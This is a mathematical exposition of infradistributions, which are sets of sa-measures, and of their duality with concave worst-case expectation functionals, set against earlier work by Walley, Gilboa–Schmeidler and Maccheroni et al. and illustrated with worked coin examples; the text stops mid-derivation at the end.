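# Infradistributions as sets of measures and as concave expectation functionals: the duality between the two forms

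## Sets of probabilities and worst-case expectations before 2020

An infradistribution is a mathematical model of a belief that assigns probabilities to some of what a person is unsure about and leaves the rest open. Economists call the open part Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The value of a payoff under such a belief is the lowest average payoff that the belief allows. Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infradistributions in 2020, as part of a theory of learning and decision for agents whose surroundings are too complicated to describe exactly.

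An infradistribution can be written either as a set of measures (assignments of weight to outcomes), each paired with a constant, or as a function that takes a payoff and returns its worst-case expectation. In August 2020 Appel and Kosoy proved that each form determines the other. Statisticians and economists had proved similar theorems decades earlier, and all of these results rest on the same convex analysis.

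### A coin with an uncertain bias

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin and knows only that its chance of heads, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.6. She has no view about which values in that range are likelier. A payoff function f fixes what she receives: f(H) on heads and f(T) on tails. For any particular p her average payoff is p·f(H) + (1−p)·f(T). Her worst-case expectation h(f) is the lowest of these averages as p runs over the range. The average moves in a straight line as p moves, so the lowest value sits at one end or the other:

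h(f) = min{ 0.3·f(H) + 0.7·f(T), 0.6·f(H) + 0.4·f(T) }.

A ticket that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails has averages 0.3 and 0.6, so h gives it 0.3. A ticket that pays 1 on tails and nothing on heads has averages 0.7 and 0.4, so h gives it 0.4. The two tickets together pay 1 whatever happens, so h gives the pair 1, which is more than 0.3 + 0.4. Under an ordinary expectation, the values of the two tickets would add up exactly to the value of the pair. Under h they add up to less because the first ticket's average is lowest when the probability of heads is 0.3, the second's is lowest when it is 0.6, and the coin cannot have both biases at once.

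Two values of h are also enough to recover the whole range of p. The value 0.3 for the heads ticket implies that p is never below 0.3. The value 0.4 for the tails ticket implies that 1−p is never below 0.4, so p is never above 0.6.

Different sets of biases can give the same h. Someone who thinks that the bias is either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.6 has the same h as someone who allows every value from 0.3 to 0.6, and so does someone who allows every value in between but excludes the two endpoints. Only one set with a given h is both convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its limit points), so h determines that set. The older theorems and Appel and Kosoy's are versions of this calculation with more outcomes and other conditions on h.

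### Measures, functionals and hyperplanes

With two outcomes, a payoff function is a pair of numbers and so is a measure. For a larger space of outcomes X, it is convenient to assume that X is a compact metric space, meaning a space with a distance in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. Any finite set is compact, and so are the interval from 0 to 1 and the space of infinite strings of bits. Payoff functions are then the continuous functions f from X to the real numbers. The distance between two of them, given by the supremum norm, is the greatest difference between their values at any point.

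A functional maps each payoff function to a number. The Riesz representation theorem shows that continuous linear functionals and finite signed measures are two descriptions of the same objects. Every linear functional that is continuous in the greatest-difference distance has the form f ↦ m(f), where m(f) is the integral of f against a unique finite signed measure m. "Signed" means that m may put negative weight on some sets. If the functional never assigns a negative number to a nonnegative payoff, m is an ordinary measure. If it also assigns 1 to the constant payoff 1, m is a probability measure.

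When f is fixed and m varies, the map m ↦ m(f) is also linear, now on the space of signed measures. The natural notion of convergence on this space is weak convergence, in which measures m₁, m₂, … converge to m when mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every payoff function f. For example, unit weights at the points 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge weakly to a unit weight at 1, although none of them puts any weight at 1. Under weak convergence, the continuous linear functions of m are exactly the maps m ↦ m(f), one for each payoff function. Two spaces related in this way are called a dual pair. Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, define a dual pair by a separation condition, which requires each nonzero element of either space to have a nonzero pairing with some element of the other.

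Now let h(f) be the lowest value of m(f) over some set of probability measures. Three properties come almost free.

- It is monotone. If f is at least as large as g everywhere, then m(f) ≥ m(g) for each m, and the lowest values keep that order.
- It is concave, which means that h(αf + (1−α)g) ≥ αh(f) + (1−α)h(g) for α between 0 and 1. Each m in the set gives the mixture αm(f) + (1−α)m(g), and this is never below the right-hand side.
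- Changing f by at most d everywhere changes h(f) by at most d, since that holds for each probability measure separately. In other words, h has Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The harder direction, recovering the set from h, uses the geometric form of the Hahn–Banach theorem. *Convex Stochastic optimization* (Perkkiö, 2025) gives the version needed here. Let C be a closed convex set in a locally convex space (one where every neighbourhood of the origin contains a convex neighbourhood), and let u be a point outside C. Then some continuous linear function takes a larger value at u than at any point of C. It follows that a closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, where a half-space is the set of points at which a continuous linear function is at most some fixed value. The theorem's proof uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice.

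Signed measures under weak convergence form a locally convex space whose continuous linear functions are payoff functions. So if a probability measure lies outside a closed convex set of probability measures, some payoff function has a lower average under that measure than under any measure in the set. In the coin example, p = 0.7 lies outside the range, and the tails ticket's average at that bias is 0.3, below the 0.4 that h assigns to it. Two different closed convex sets of probability measures therefore always have different h.

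### Convex conjugates

By Hahn–Banach the set is recoverable from h. The convex conjugate is a formula that recovers it. For a convex function F on payoff functions, its conjugate is a function of signed measures:

F*(m) = the supremum over all f of m(f) − F(f).

The operation is also called the Legendre–Fenchel transform. A worst-case expectation h is concave, so one first replaces it with the convex function F(f) = −h(−f).

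For a function F of one real variable, F*(v) is the supremum of vx − F(x) over all real x. Perkkiö suggests reading F*(v) geometrically, as the smallest number a for which the line vx − a stays on or below the graph of F. In the coin example, if we consider only bets that pay x on heads and nothing on tails, where x may be negative, then h = min{0.3x, 0.6x}. The flipped function is F(x) = max{0.3x, 0.6x}, and its graph is a bent line with slope 0.3 to the left of zero and slope 0.6 to the right.

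We can find F*(v) by treating positive and negative x separately. For positive x, the expression vx − F(x) equals (v − 0.6)x, which grows without limit if v > 0.6 and is otherwise at most 0. For negative x, it equals (v − 0.3)x, which grows without limit if v < 0.3 and is otherwise at most 0. At x = 0 it is 0. Hence F*(v) is 0 when v lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the range of biases, and +∞ everywhere else. Conjugating again gives the supremum of vx over v in that range, which is max{0.3x, 0.6x}, the original F(x).

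For a curved function such as F(x) = x²/2, the expression vx − x²/2 is largest at x = v, so F*(v) = v²/2. This conjugate gives every slope v a finite penalty that grows with its distance from zero, instead of sorting slopes into allowed and forbidden.

The Fenchel–Moreau theorem gives the condition under which conjugating a function F twice returns F. In Agrawal and Horel's version, F** is never above F, and the two are equal exactly when F is convex, lower semicontinuous and proper, leaving aside the constant functions +∞ and −∞. A function is proper if it never takes the value −∞ and is finite somewhere. It is lower semicontinuous if, for each number t, the set of points where it is at most t is closed.

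Both of the main hypotheses are needed for F** = F. First, let F be 0 for x < 1 and +∞ for x ≥ 1. This function is convex, but the set where F ≤ 0 lacks its endpoint, and F** differs from F by taking the value 0 at x = 1. Now let F(x) be the distance from x to the nearer of −1 and 1. This function is continuous but not convex, since it rises to 1 at x = 0 between its zeros at −1 and 1, whereas F** is 0 on the whole interval [−1, 1].

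Perkkiö's proof uses the region on or above the graph of F. When F satisfies the hypotheses, this region is closed and convex, so it is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space with a non-vertical boundary corresponds to an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) lying below F, and F** is the pointwise supremum of these functions. Vertical boundaries appear where F jumps to +∞, and they are not graphs of functions. For these, Perkkiö takes an affine function that already lies below F and adds a large multiple of the function that defines the boundary. The sum still lies below F where F is finite, and it rises as steeply as one likes on the far side of the boundary.

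### Walley's lower envelope theorem

The statistician Peter Walley published the standard account of imprecise probability in 1991. His starting point is betting. A gamble is a bounded function from a nonempty set of outcomes to the real numbers, with no requirement of continuity, and a lower prevision gives for each gamble the highest price at which a person is willing to buy it. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, set out the conditions. When the gambles under consideration form a linear space, a lower prevision h is coherent if, for all gambles f and g and every number t ≥ 0,

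- h(f) ≥ inf f (she will pay at least the least that f can return),
- h(tf) = t·h(f),
- h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g).

The list omits monotonicity because the listed conditions imply it. If g ≥ f, then h(g) ≥ h(f) + h(g − f), and the last term is at least the infimum of g − f, which is not negative. The conditions also imply that adding a constant μ to a gamble adds exactly μ to its price. The second and third conditions together make h concave.

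Walley's theorem is that h is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of the linear previsions that dominate it. A linear prevision is a linear functional that is nonnegative on nonnegative gambles and gives 1 to the constant 1. It dominates h if its value at f is at least h(f) for every gamble f, and h is the lower envelope of these previsions if h(f) is the least of their values at f, for every f. Bickis writes in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference* that working with lower and upper previsions means replacing a probability measure with a set of them. Such a set is usually called a credal set.

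The proof again uses Hahn–Banach, this time in the version that extends linear functionals. For any gamble f₀, the map sending t·f₀ to t·h(f₀) is a linear functional on the multiples of f₀, and it dominates h there. Hahn–Banach extends it to a linear functional on all gambles that still dominates h. By the first coherence condition, the extension is nonnegative on nonnegative gambles and gives 1 to the constant 1, so it is a linear prevision. Hence for every f₀, some linear prevision dominates h everywhere and equals h at f₀.

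Linear previsions on all bounded gambles correspond to probabilities that need only be finitely additive, whereas a measure is usually required to be countably additive. This weaker condition results from admitting every bounded function. If we consider only continuous payoffs on a compact space, linear previsions correspond to countably additive probability measures by the Riesz theorem.

People rarely state prices for every gamble, and the theory doesn't require them to. Suppose the woman with the coin has announced only that she would pay 0.3 for the heads ticket and 0.4 for the tails ticket. The probabilities of heads consistent with both prices are those from 0.3 to 0.6, and their lower envelope extends her two prices to all other bets. De Cooman and colleagues call this the natural extension. They also show that the price of a bet equals the highest total value, at her stated prices,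 of any combination of priced gambles and cash that never pays more than the bet. For example, a bet that pays 2 on heads and 1 on tails pays exactly the same as one heads ticket plus 1 in cash, so its price is 1.3. The lower envelope gives the same price, because the bet's expected value is 1.3 when the probability of heads is 0.3 and 1.6 when it is 0.6. If she had announced 0.7 and 0.4 instead, a seller could charge her 1.1 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1. No probability is consistent with both of those prices, so the set is empty.

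A third description uses the set of gambles a person accepts instead of prices. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, draw each gamble on a coin as a point (g₁, g₂) in the plane, whose coordinates are the payoffs for the two outcomes. Someone who knows that the coin is fair accepts every gamble with g₁ + g₂ ≥ 0, which is a half-plane. Someone who knows nothing accepts only the quadrant where neither payoff is negative. For a coin with bias between 0.3 and 0.6, the region is a wedge between these two, where 0.3g₁ + 0.7g₂ and 0.6g₁ + 0.4g₂ are both at least zero. The price h(f) is the largest μ for which f − μ lies in the wedge. Benavoli and colleagues prove that coherent sets of acceptable gambles match closed convex sets of finitely additive probabilities one to one. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics*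 (2025) gives the corresponding one-to-one statement for lower previsions in a finite-dimensional setting, where the sets must be nonempty, closed and convex.

### Maxmin and variational preferences

Economists reached the same mathematics by starting from preferences. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler considered a preference ordering over acts. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, and mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries in each state. The independence axiom of expected-utility theory says that if a person prefers f to g, she also prefers a mixture of f with any third act to a mixture of g with that act in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. They called this weaker axiom certainty-independence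 and added another, uncertainty aversion, which says that a person who is indifferent between f and g likes any mixture of the two at least as much as f.

The conditions are that the ordering is complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, and that it satisfies certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. They hold if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a nonempty, closed, convex set C of finitely additive probabilities such that the person ranks each act f by the minimum expectation of u(f) over C. If she also prefers at least one act to another (non-degeneracy), C is unique.

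The coin shows why full independence had to be dropped. In units of utility, let f pay 1 on heads and g pay 0.75 on tails, and nothing otherwise. Both have worst-case expectation 0.3, so she is indifferent between them. An equal mixture pays 0.5 on heads and 0.375 on tails, so its expectation is 0.4125 if the probability of heads is 0.3 and 0.45 if it is 0.6. She strictly prefers the mixture because f and g hedge each other, whereas full independence would make her indifferent between the mixture and either bet. Mixing f and g each with the same constant, in the same proportion, provides no hedge, so she remains indifferent between the results.

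For the functional h, certainty-independence gives h(f + μ) = h(f) + μ and h(tf) = t·h(f), and uncertainty aversion adds h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g). Walley assumed these same conditions for prices, but here they are derived from choices. It seems fair to regard the two theorems as the same mathematical result, justified in two ways.

The condition h(tf) = t·h(f) is the one that a cautious person might well drop. It requires her attitude to a bet to stay the same when the stakes double. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, removed it. They weakened certainty-independence so that the constant act may change but the proportion may not: if a person prefers f to g after mixing both with one constant act, she still prefers f after a switch to another constant act in the same proportion. With the other axioms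 as before, she ranks acts by

V(f) = min over p of { E[u(f), p] + c(p) },

where p now runs over all probabilities. The penalty c takes values from 0 to +∞. It is convex and lower semicontinuous, and its lowest value is 0.

Maxmin is the case where c is 0 on C and +∞ outside it, like the conjugate of the bent line. Maccheroni and colleagues also recover the multiplier preferences that Hansen and Sargent use in macroeconomics. For these, the penalty measures how far p is from a reference probability. The same additive term appears in the theory of previsions, independently of utilities. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) contains an envelope theorem that adds a number α(P) to the expectation under each probability P. The lowest total is a lower prevision that is convex in the sense used for previsions but need not be coherent.

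Suppose the coin has the graded penalty c(p) = 2(p − 0.5)², which allows every bias but penalizes those farther from one half more heavily. For a bet that pays x on heads and nothing on tails, with x between 0 and 2, the minimum falls at p = 0.5 − x/4, and the value of the bet is x/2 − x²/8. The bet is worth 0.375 when x = 1 and 0.5 when x = 2. Doubling the payoff less than doubles the value because the minimum moves from p = 0.25 to p = 0. Adding a constant to both payoffs still adds that constant to the value.

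If h is the functional on utility payoffs and c is the penalty, then F(f) = −h(−f) is the maximum over p of p(f) − c(p), so F is the conjugate of c. Since c is convex, lower semicontinuous and proper, the Fenchel–Moreau theorem implies that c is also the conjugate of F. The functional and the penalty therefore determine each other, provided that the functional is defined for payoffs of every size. If utilities are bounded, more than one penalty can give the same preferences.

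### The fixed total mass

In all three theorems, every measure has total mass 1 because of the rule for constants. Suppose h(f + μ) = h(f) + μ, so that F obeys the same rule. F*(m) is the supremum of m(f) − F(f) over f, and replacing f by f + μ changes m(f) − F(f) by μ·(m(1) − 1). If m(1) ≠ 1, a large μ of the right sign makes m(f) − F(f) arbitrarily large, so F*(m) is +∞ and the representation excludes m. Monotonicity excludes measures with negative parts by a similar argument.

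Sebastian Maaß had loosened this a little with exact functionals. These keep monotonicity and the second and third coherence conditions, and otherwise require only h(f + μ) = h(f) + h(μ). De Cooman and colleagues prove that an exact functional is a coherent lower prevision times a nonnegative number. The measures in the set can therefore have a total mass other than 1, but they must all have the same mass.

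Appel and Kosoy needed sets containing measures of different total mass in order to handle learning from evidence. Suppose a person has two candidate probability measures and no odds between them. One gave probability 0.5 to what she has just seen, and the other gave it 0.01. If she updates each by Bayes' rule and is again wholly unsure which is right, she loses the fifty-fold difference in how well they predicted the evidence. She can keep that difference by restricting each measure to the outcomes consistent with the evidence without renormalizing, which leaves masses of 0.5 and 0.01.

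Keeping only the masses makes the problem worse, however. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the measure of mass 0.01 gives a value of at most 0.01, so it will usually be the worst case and determine the decision, even though it predicted the evidence badly. The masses omit the value that the decision-maker would have received under that measure if the evidence had turned out otherwise. The constant b in a pair (m,b) stores this value, and the pair assigns a payoff function f the value m(f) + b.

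Appel and Kosoy considered a player who sees the toss of a fair coin, then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two games she is in. The first game pays 1 if her word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever she says. If the coin lands heads, the second game pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the plan of always saying "tails" has expected payoffs of 0.5 in the first game and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. The plan of matching the coin has expected payoffs of 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The best plan in the worst case is therefore always to say "tails".

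Suppose the coin lands heads. If she updates within each game, "heads" gives 1 or 0 and "tails" gives 0 or 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so she no longer has a reason to follow the plan. Suppose instead that she keeps the half-weight on heads in each game and adds what the plan yields on the tails branch, which is 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second. Then "heads" is worth 1 and 0.25 in the two games, and "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 and 0.5, so her choice after the toss agrees with the plan she made before it. Decision theorists call this agreement dynamic consistency.

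The constant in each pair was already in the literature, since a variational penalty also assigns a constant to a measure. Those measures all have mass 1, whereas in an infradistribution both the mass and the constant vary from one member of the set to the next. Gilboa and Schmeidler had also published a dynamically consistent rule equivalent to the infradistribution update rule in 1993. They treated beliefs as orderings of actions and used neither sets of pairs nor expectation functionals, so the question of when two different sets of pairs represent the same belief did not arise.

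## August 2020: when two sets of measures express the same belief

The belief that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6 can be written as a set of pairs (m,0), with one probability measure m for each bias. Adding the pair (0,1), whose measure is zero, gives a different set. This pair assigns every payoff function the value 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected payoff under each bias is at most 1, so the new pair never lowers the worst case and both sets give the same worst-case expectations.

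*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa), requires the theory to merge such "secretly equivalent" sets. This takes a definition of equivalence, a standard representative for each class of equivalent sets, and a proof that any two different representatives differ in some worst-case expectation. According to the post, Kosoy contributed almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled out the proofs and wrote everything up.

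For a nonempty set B of pairs and a continuous f from X to [0,1], let

E_B(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m,b) in B.

Two sets A and B are equivalent if E_A(f) = E_B(f) for every such f. This definition depends on the worst-case rule. Under Hurwicz's rule, which weighs the best case against the worst, adding a pair with a high value can change a decision without changing any worst case.

### Points that never lower a value

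Suppose (m,b) is in B. Adding the point (m,b) + (m\*,b\*) doesn't change the belief B expresses, whatever else B contains, if m\*(f) + b\* ≥ 0 for every f with values in [0,1]. To check this condition, we need the lowest possible value of m\*(f).

Any finite signed measure splits into a positive part and a negative part that sit on disjoint regions of X. The function that makes m\*(f) lowest is 1 on the region where m\* is negative and 0 elsewhere, and its integral is m\*⁻(1), the whole of the negative weight. This function usually jumps, so it is not a payoff function. But continuous functions with values in [0,1] can come as close to it as one likes, if we measure the error by its integral against the absolute size of m\*. So the infimum of m\*(f) is m\*⁻(1), and the displacement is harmless exactly when

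b\* + m\*⁻(1) ≥ 0.

Appel and Kosoy call a pair that satisfies this inequality an sa-measure. The constant must be at least as large as the total negative weight. An a-measure, which has no negative weight and a constant b ≥ 0, is a special case.

The sa-measures form a closed convex cone, meaning that sums, nonnegative multiples and limits of sa-measures are again sa-measures. All three properties hold because the cone is the set of pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f, and the condition for each f defines a closed half-space with the origin on its boundary.

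It may seem odd to bring in negative weights when the belief itself consists of ordinary measures. The pair (0,1) shows why they are needed. To reach it from (μ,0), where μ is a probability measure, one has to add (−μ,1). Both endpoints are a-measures, but the step between them is not, so adding only a-measures would miss a harmless point. Diffractor and Vanessa compare these negative measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which turn up in intermediate steps and not in final results. (Appel and Kosoy later used a smaller cone for payoffs that can exceed 1.)

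There are now three ways to enlarge B without changing E_B.

- Take the closure. The value m(f) + b varies continuously with (m,b), so a limit of points in B cannot have a value below the infimum.
- Take the convex hull. The value of a mixture is the same mixture of the values, so it is never below the lowest of them.
- Take the upper completion, B plus the cone, which contains every sum of a point of B and an sa-measure.

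### A space with one outcome

When X has a single point, we can draw all of this in a plane. A measure is a number m, a payoff function is a number t between 0 and 1, and the pair (m,b) has the value mt + b. The sa-measures are the pairs with b ≥ max(0, −m). With m on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, they fill a wedge with its corner at the origin. One edge runs right along the horizontal axis, and the other runs up and to the left through (−1,1).

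Let B consist of the two points (2,0) and (1/2,1/2). Their values are 2t and t/2 + 1/2, which cross at t = 1/3. The convex hull adds the segment between the two points. The upper completion then places a copy of the wedge at every point of the segment. The copies fill everything on or above a bent line that descends from the upper left through (−1,2) and (0,1) to (1/2,1/2), follows the segment to (2,0), and continues right along the horizontal axis.

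Most points in this region can be written as another point of the region plus a nonzero sa-measure. For example, (0,1) is (1/2,1/2) plus (−1/2,1/2), and (3,0) is (2,0) plus (1,0). A minimal point is one that cannot be written this way. Subtracting a nonzero sa-measure from a point moves it left, down and to the right at 45 degrees, or some combination of the two. The segment falls one unit for every three it travels to the right, so any of these moves from a point on it ends below the bent line, outside the region. The minimal points are therefore exactly the points of the segment, endpoints included.

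The example also shows why the convex hull is needed. The two wedges at (2,0) and (1/2,1/2) do not cover the segment's midpoint, (5/4,1/4), because no single point of B has a value at least as low as the midpoint's for every t. Adding the midpoint would still leave the worst-case expectations unchanged, since (2,0) has a value at least as low when t ≤ 1/3 and (1/2,1/2) does when t ≥ 1/3. Appel and Kosoy proved that when B is closed and convex, its upper completion contains every point p such that, for each f, some point of B has a value at least as low as p's. So the upper completion of a closed convex set is the largest set with the same worst-case expectations.

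### From positive functionals to payoff functions

The proof of that, and the proof that inequivalent sets disagree somewhere, again use Hahn–Banach separation. This gives a continuous linear function with no obvious connection to payoffs between 0 and 1, but Appel and Kosoy's first theorem provides the connection.

A positive functional is a continuous linear function φ of pairs that is nonnegative on every sa-measure. Any payoff function f with values in [0,1] gives one, namely (m,b) ↦ m(f) + b, and multiplying by a constant c ≥ 0 gives another. The theorem is that there are no others. Every positive functional has the form

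φ(m,b) = c·(m(f) + b), with c ≥ 0 and f continuous from X to [0,1].

The proof recovers f by feeding φ one point of X at a time. Write δₓ for the measure that puts weight 1 at x and nothing elsewhere, and let c = φ(0,1). Both (δₓ,0) and (−δₓ,1) are sa-measures, so φ is nonnegative on each of them. The two inequalities give

0 ≤ φ(δₓ,0) ≤ c.

If c > 0, let f(x) = φ(δₓ,0)/c. This function lies between 0 and 1, and it is continuous because φ is continuous and δₓ varies continuously with x under weak convergence.

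The last step is to go from point masses to all measures. Tausk (2024) proves in *Weak\* Topology for the Space of Finite Measures on a Topological Space* that finite combinations of point masses come arbitrarily close to every finite signed measure. By the definition of f, φ(m,0) and c·m(f) agree on point masses. They agree on finite combinations because both are linear, and on all other finite signed measures because both are continuous. Adding φ(0,b) = cb gives the formula. If c = 0, the inequalities imply that φ is zero on every point mass, so by the same approximation it is zero everywhere.

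In the one-point case, the theorem follows from simple arithmetic. A linear function pm + cb is nonnegative on the wedge if it is nonnegative on the two edges, which pass through (1,0) and (−1,1). These two conditions are p ≥ 0 and c ≥ p. When c > 0, the payoff is t = p/c.

### Every point lies above a minimal one

In the plane, each point of the region clearly sits above some point of the segment. Appel and Kosoy's second theorem gives the general result that every point in a nonempty closed set B of sa-measures is a minimal point plus an sa-measure. This needs proof because, with infinitely many outcomes, one could conceivably keep subtracting sa-measures forever and never reach a minimal point.

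Given a point M = (m,b) of B, we say that N lies below M if M − N is an sa-measure. The points of B below M have bounded constants and bounded weights. For any such point N, the constants of N and M − N are nonnegative and add up to b. The size of an sa-measure's negative weight is at most its constant, so N and M − N together have at most b of negative weight. Their measures add up to m, so their positive weights total at most m(1) + b.

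Those bounds make the set of points below M compact. A signed measure is a multiple of one probability measure minus a multiple of another. The multiples here are bounded, and the probability measures on a compact metric space form a compact space. Any sequence of points below M therefore has a convergent subsequence, and its limit is still in B and below M because B and the cone are closed.

Now take a chain in B, meaning a set of points where, given any two, one lies below the other. For each point of the chain, the points of B below it form a nonempty compact set. These sets are nested, so they have a common point, which lies below the whole chain. Zorn's lemma then gives, for each point of B, a minimal point below it. The lemma also requires that two different points never lie below each other, which holds because a pair and its negative are both sa-measures only when the pair is zero.

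Appel and Kosoy suspected that one could avoid Zorn's lemma, and in this setting one can, by using the constant payoff 1/2. For any sa-measure, m(1/2) + b is at least (m⁺(1) + b)/2, since the negative weight can cancel no more than b/2. So this value is strictly positive unless the sa-measure is zero. The points of B below M form a compact set, so one of them minimizes m(1/2) + b. If that point were another point of B plus a nonzero sa-measure, the other point would also lie below M and would have a smaller value. So the minimizing point is a minimal point of B.

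Since an sa-measure never contributes a negative value, E_B(f) is the infimum over the minimal points alone. Upper completion doesn't change the minimal points, and adding the cone to them gives the whole upper completion. A smaller set sometimes gives the same values. In the one-point example, the two endpoints of the segment are enough.

### Two different sets disagree somewhere

Suppose A and B are different sets, both nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete. Then one of them, say B, contains a point M that is not in A. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a continuous linear functional φ with φ(M) strictly below the infimum of φ over A.

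This φ must be a positive functional. Suppose φ(P) were negative for some sa-measure P. Adding ever larger multiples of P to any point of A would give points that stay in A, by upper completeness, but on which φ falls without limit, contradicting the lower bound φ(M). So φ has the form c·(m(f) + b), with c > 0 because φ is not zero. Dividing by c shows that the value of M at f is strictly below E_A(f). Since M is in B, E_B(f) < E_A(f), so the two sets disagree on the payoff function f.

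For example, (1,0) lies outside the region built from (2,0) and (1/2,1/2). Its value at payoff t is t, which equals the region's worst case at t = 0 and t = 1, so neither of those payoffs separates the point from the region. The payoff t = 1/2 does separate them, because the point's value there is 1/2 and the region's worst case is 3/4.

For sets that are not upper-complete, one applies the result to their upper completions, which requires the upper completion of a closed set B to be closed. The upper completion is the sum of B and the cone of sa-measures, and a sum of two closed sets can fail to be closed. In the plane, for example, adding the horizontal axis to the set of points on or above the curve b = 1/m, for m > 0, gives every point with b > 0, which is not a closed set. This happens because points far out in one set combine with points far out in the other to give sums that stay close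 together. That cannot happen with sa-measures. If the sums Nₙ + Pₙ converge, with Nₙ in B and Pₙ in the cone, then both sequences are bounded, by the same argument about constants and weights as before. They therefore have convergent subsequences, and the limit of the sums is a point of B plus an sa-measure.

Two nonempty closed convex sets of sa-measures have the same worst-case expectations if and only if they have the same minimal points. For an arbitrary nonempty set of sa-measures, the standard representative is the upper completion of its closed convex hull. Appel and Kosoy described the three theorems as fairly elementary and thought that someone had probably already proved them in more generality in convex analysis.

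### Replacing the metric

These arguments all use weak convergence. Appel and Kosoy originally used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is closely related to the Wasserstein distance between probability measures. This metric compares two measures by the greatest difference between their integrals of a function whose values at any two points of X differ by no more than the distance between those points.

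A reader pointed out that under this metric m(f) + b need not be a continuous function of (m,b), so a payoff function need not give a positive functional. The reader's counterexample was f(x) = x^(1/3) on the interval from 0 to 1, which is continuous but infinitely steep at 0. A sequence of measures that Tausk uses for a similar purpose shows the failure. Let mₙ put weight √n at the point 1/n and weight −√n at 0. If a function's values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them, its integral is at most √n · 1/n = 1/√n in absolute value, so mₙ converges to zero in the metric. But the integral of the cube root is √n · n^(−1/3) = n^(1/6), which grows without limit.

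The first theorem also no longer matched the definition of equivalence, which used all continuous payoff functions. In the metric, δₓ and δᵧ are no farther apart than x and y, so the function recovered from a continuous φ can change only at a bounded rate. The positive functionals would have corresponded only to payoff functions with such a bound. The reader added that the signed measures are not complete in the norm that goes with this metric, so they do not form a Banach space, contrary to what the post had said.

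Appel and Kosoy removed the metric from their definitions and adopted weak convergence. The continuous linear functions of m are then exactly the maps m ↦ m(f), so positive functionals and payoff functions match again, and Hahn–Banach separation still applies. Total variation, another familiar distance between measures, would have made too many functionals continuous instead of too few. For example, it makes the map m ↦ m(S) continuous for every measurable set S, although the indicator function of S is usually discontinuous.

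The original error had little effect on the results, because sequences like mₙ cannot converge inside the cone. For (mₙ,bₙ) to be an sa-measure, bₙ must be at least √n, so the constants grow without limit. In general, a convergent sequence of sa-measures has bounded constants and bounded total mass, so its positive and negative weights are bounded too. On bounded sets, a sequence converges in the metric exactly when it converges weakly.

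The same bound removes a difficulty with weak convergence. Tausk shows that when X is infinite, no metric on the whole space of signed measures produces weak convergence. Without a metric, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences and still not be closed. But Tausk also shows that such a metric exists on every bounded set of signed measures when X is a compact metric space. Within the cone, all points sufficiently near a given sa-measure lie in one bounded set, so the proofs that use sequences are valid there.

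## The first theorem: functions with values between 0 and 1

Any two different closed, convex, upper-complete sets give different worst-case expectations for some payoff function, so the worst-case expectations determine the set. Using this fact requires knowing which functionals can arise as worst-case expectations and how to compute the set from the functional. Appel and Kosoy answered both questions for payoffs between 0 and 1 in August 2020, in their Theorems 4 and 5.

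### The two statements

In this first version of the theory, an infradistribution is a set H of sa-measures on a compact metric space X that meets the following conditions.

- H is nonempty, closed and convex.
- H is upper-complete: a point of H plus an sa-measure is again a point of H.
- Every minimal point of H is an a-measure, so its measure has no negative part.
- The map f ↦ E_H(f) is uniformly continuous on functions with values in [0,1]. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that changing f by less than δ everywhere changes E_H(f) by less than ε, whatever f is.
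- E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the constant payoffs.

H is a bounded infradistribution if, in addition, there is a number L such that no minimal point has total mass λ greater than L.

Theorem 4 goes from the set to the functional. For every continuous function f from X to the real numbers, including those with values outside [0,1], let

h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m,b) in H.

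If H is an infradistribution, then h is concave, monotone and uniformly continuous on the functions with values in [0,1], with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If H is bounded, h is also Lipschitz on these functions. If f takes any value outside [0,1], then h(f) = −∞.

Theorem 5 goes from the functional to the set. Suppose h has all the properties just listed, with or without the Lipschitz condition. Let

H = the set of all (m,b) with b ≥ sup over f of h(f) − m(f),

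where m may be any finite signed measure. Then H is an infradistribution, and it is bounded if h is Lipschitz. The two constructions also undo each other. Computing worst-case expectations from this H gives back h, and if h came from an infradistribution in the first place, H is that infradistribution.

A probability measure μ has the functional h(f) = μ(f). A pair (m,b) belongs to H when m(f) + b ≥ μ(f) for every f with values in [0,1], or equivalently when (m − μ, b) is an sa-measure. So H is the point (μ,0) plus the cone of sa-measures, and (μ,0) is its only minimal point. As functionals, ordinary expectations differ from other infradistributions only in being linear rather than merely concave. Appel and Kosoy considered this the main reason so many concepts of probability theory have counterparts for infradistributions.

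### Where the formula for the set comes from

The formula in Theorem 5 is a convex conjugate with its signs rearranged. Since h is concave, we again work with the convex function F(f) = −h(−f). It is finite when f has values between −1 and 0, and +∞ for every other f. By the definition of the conjugate,

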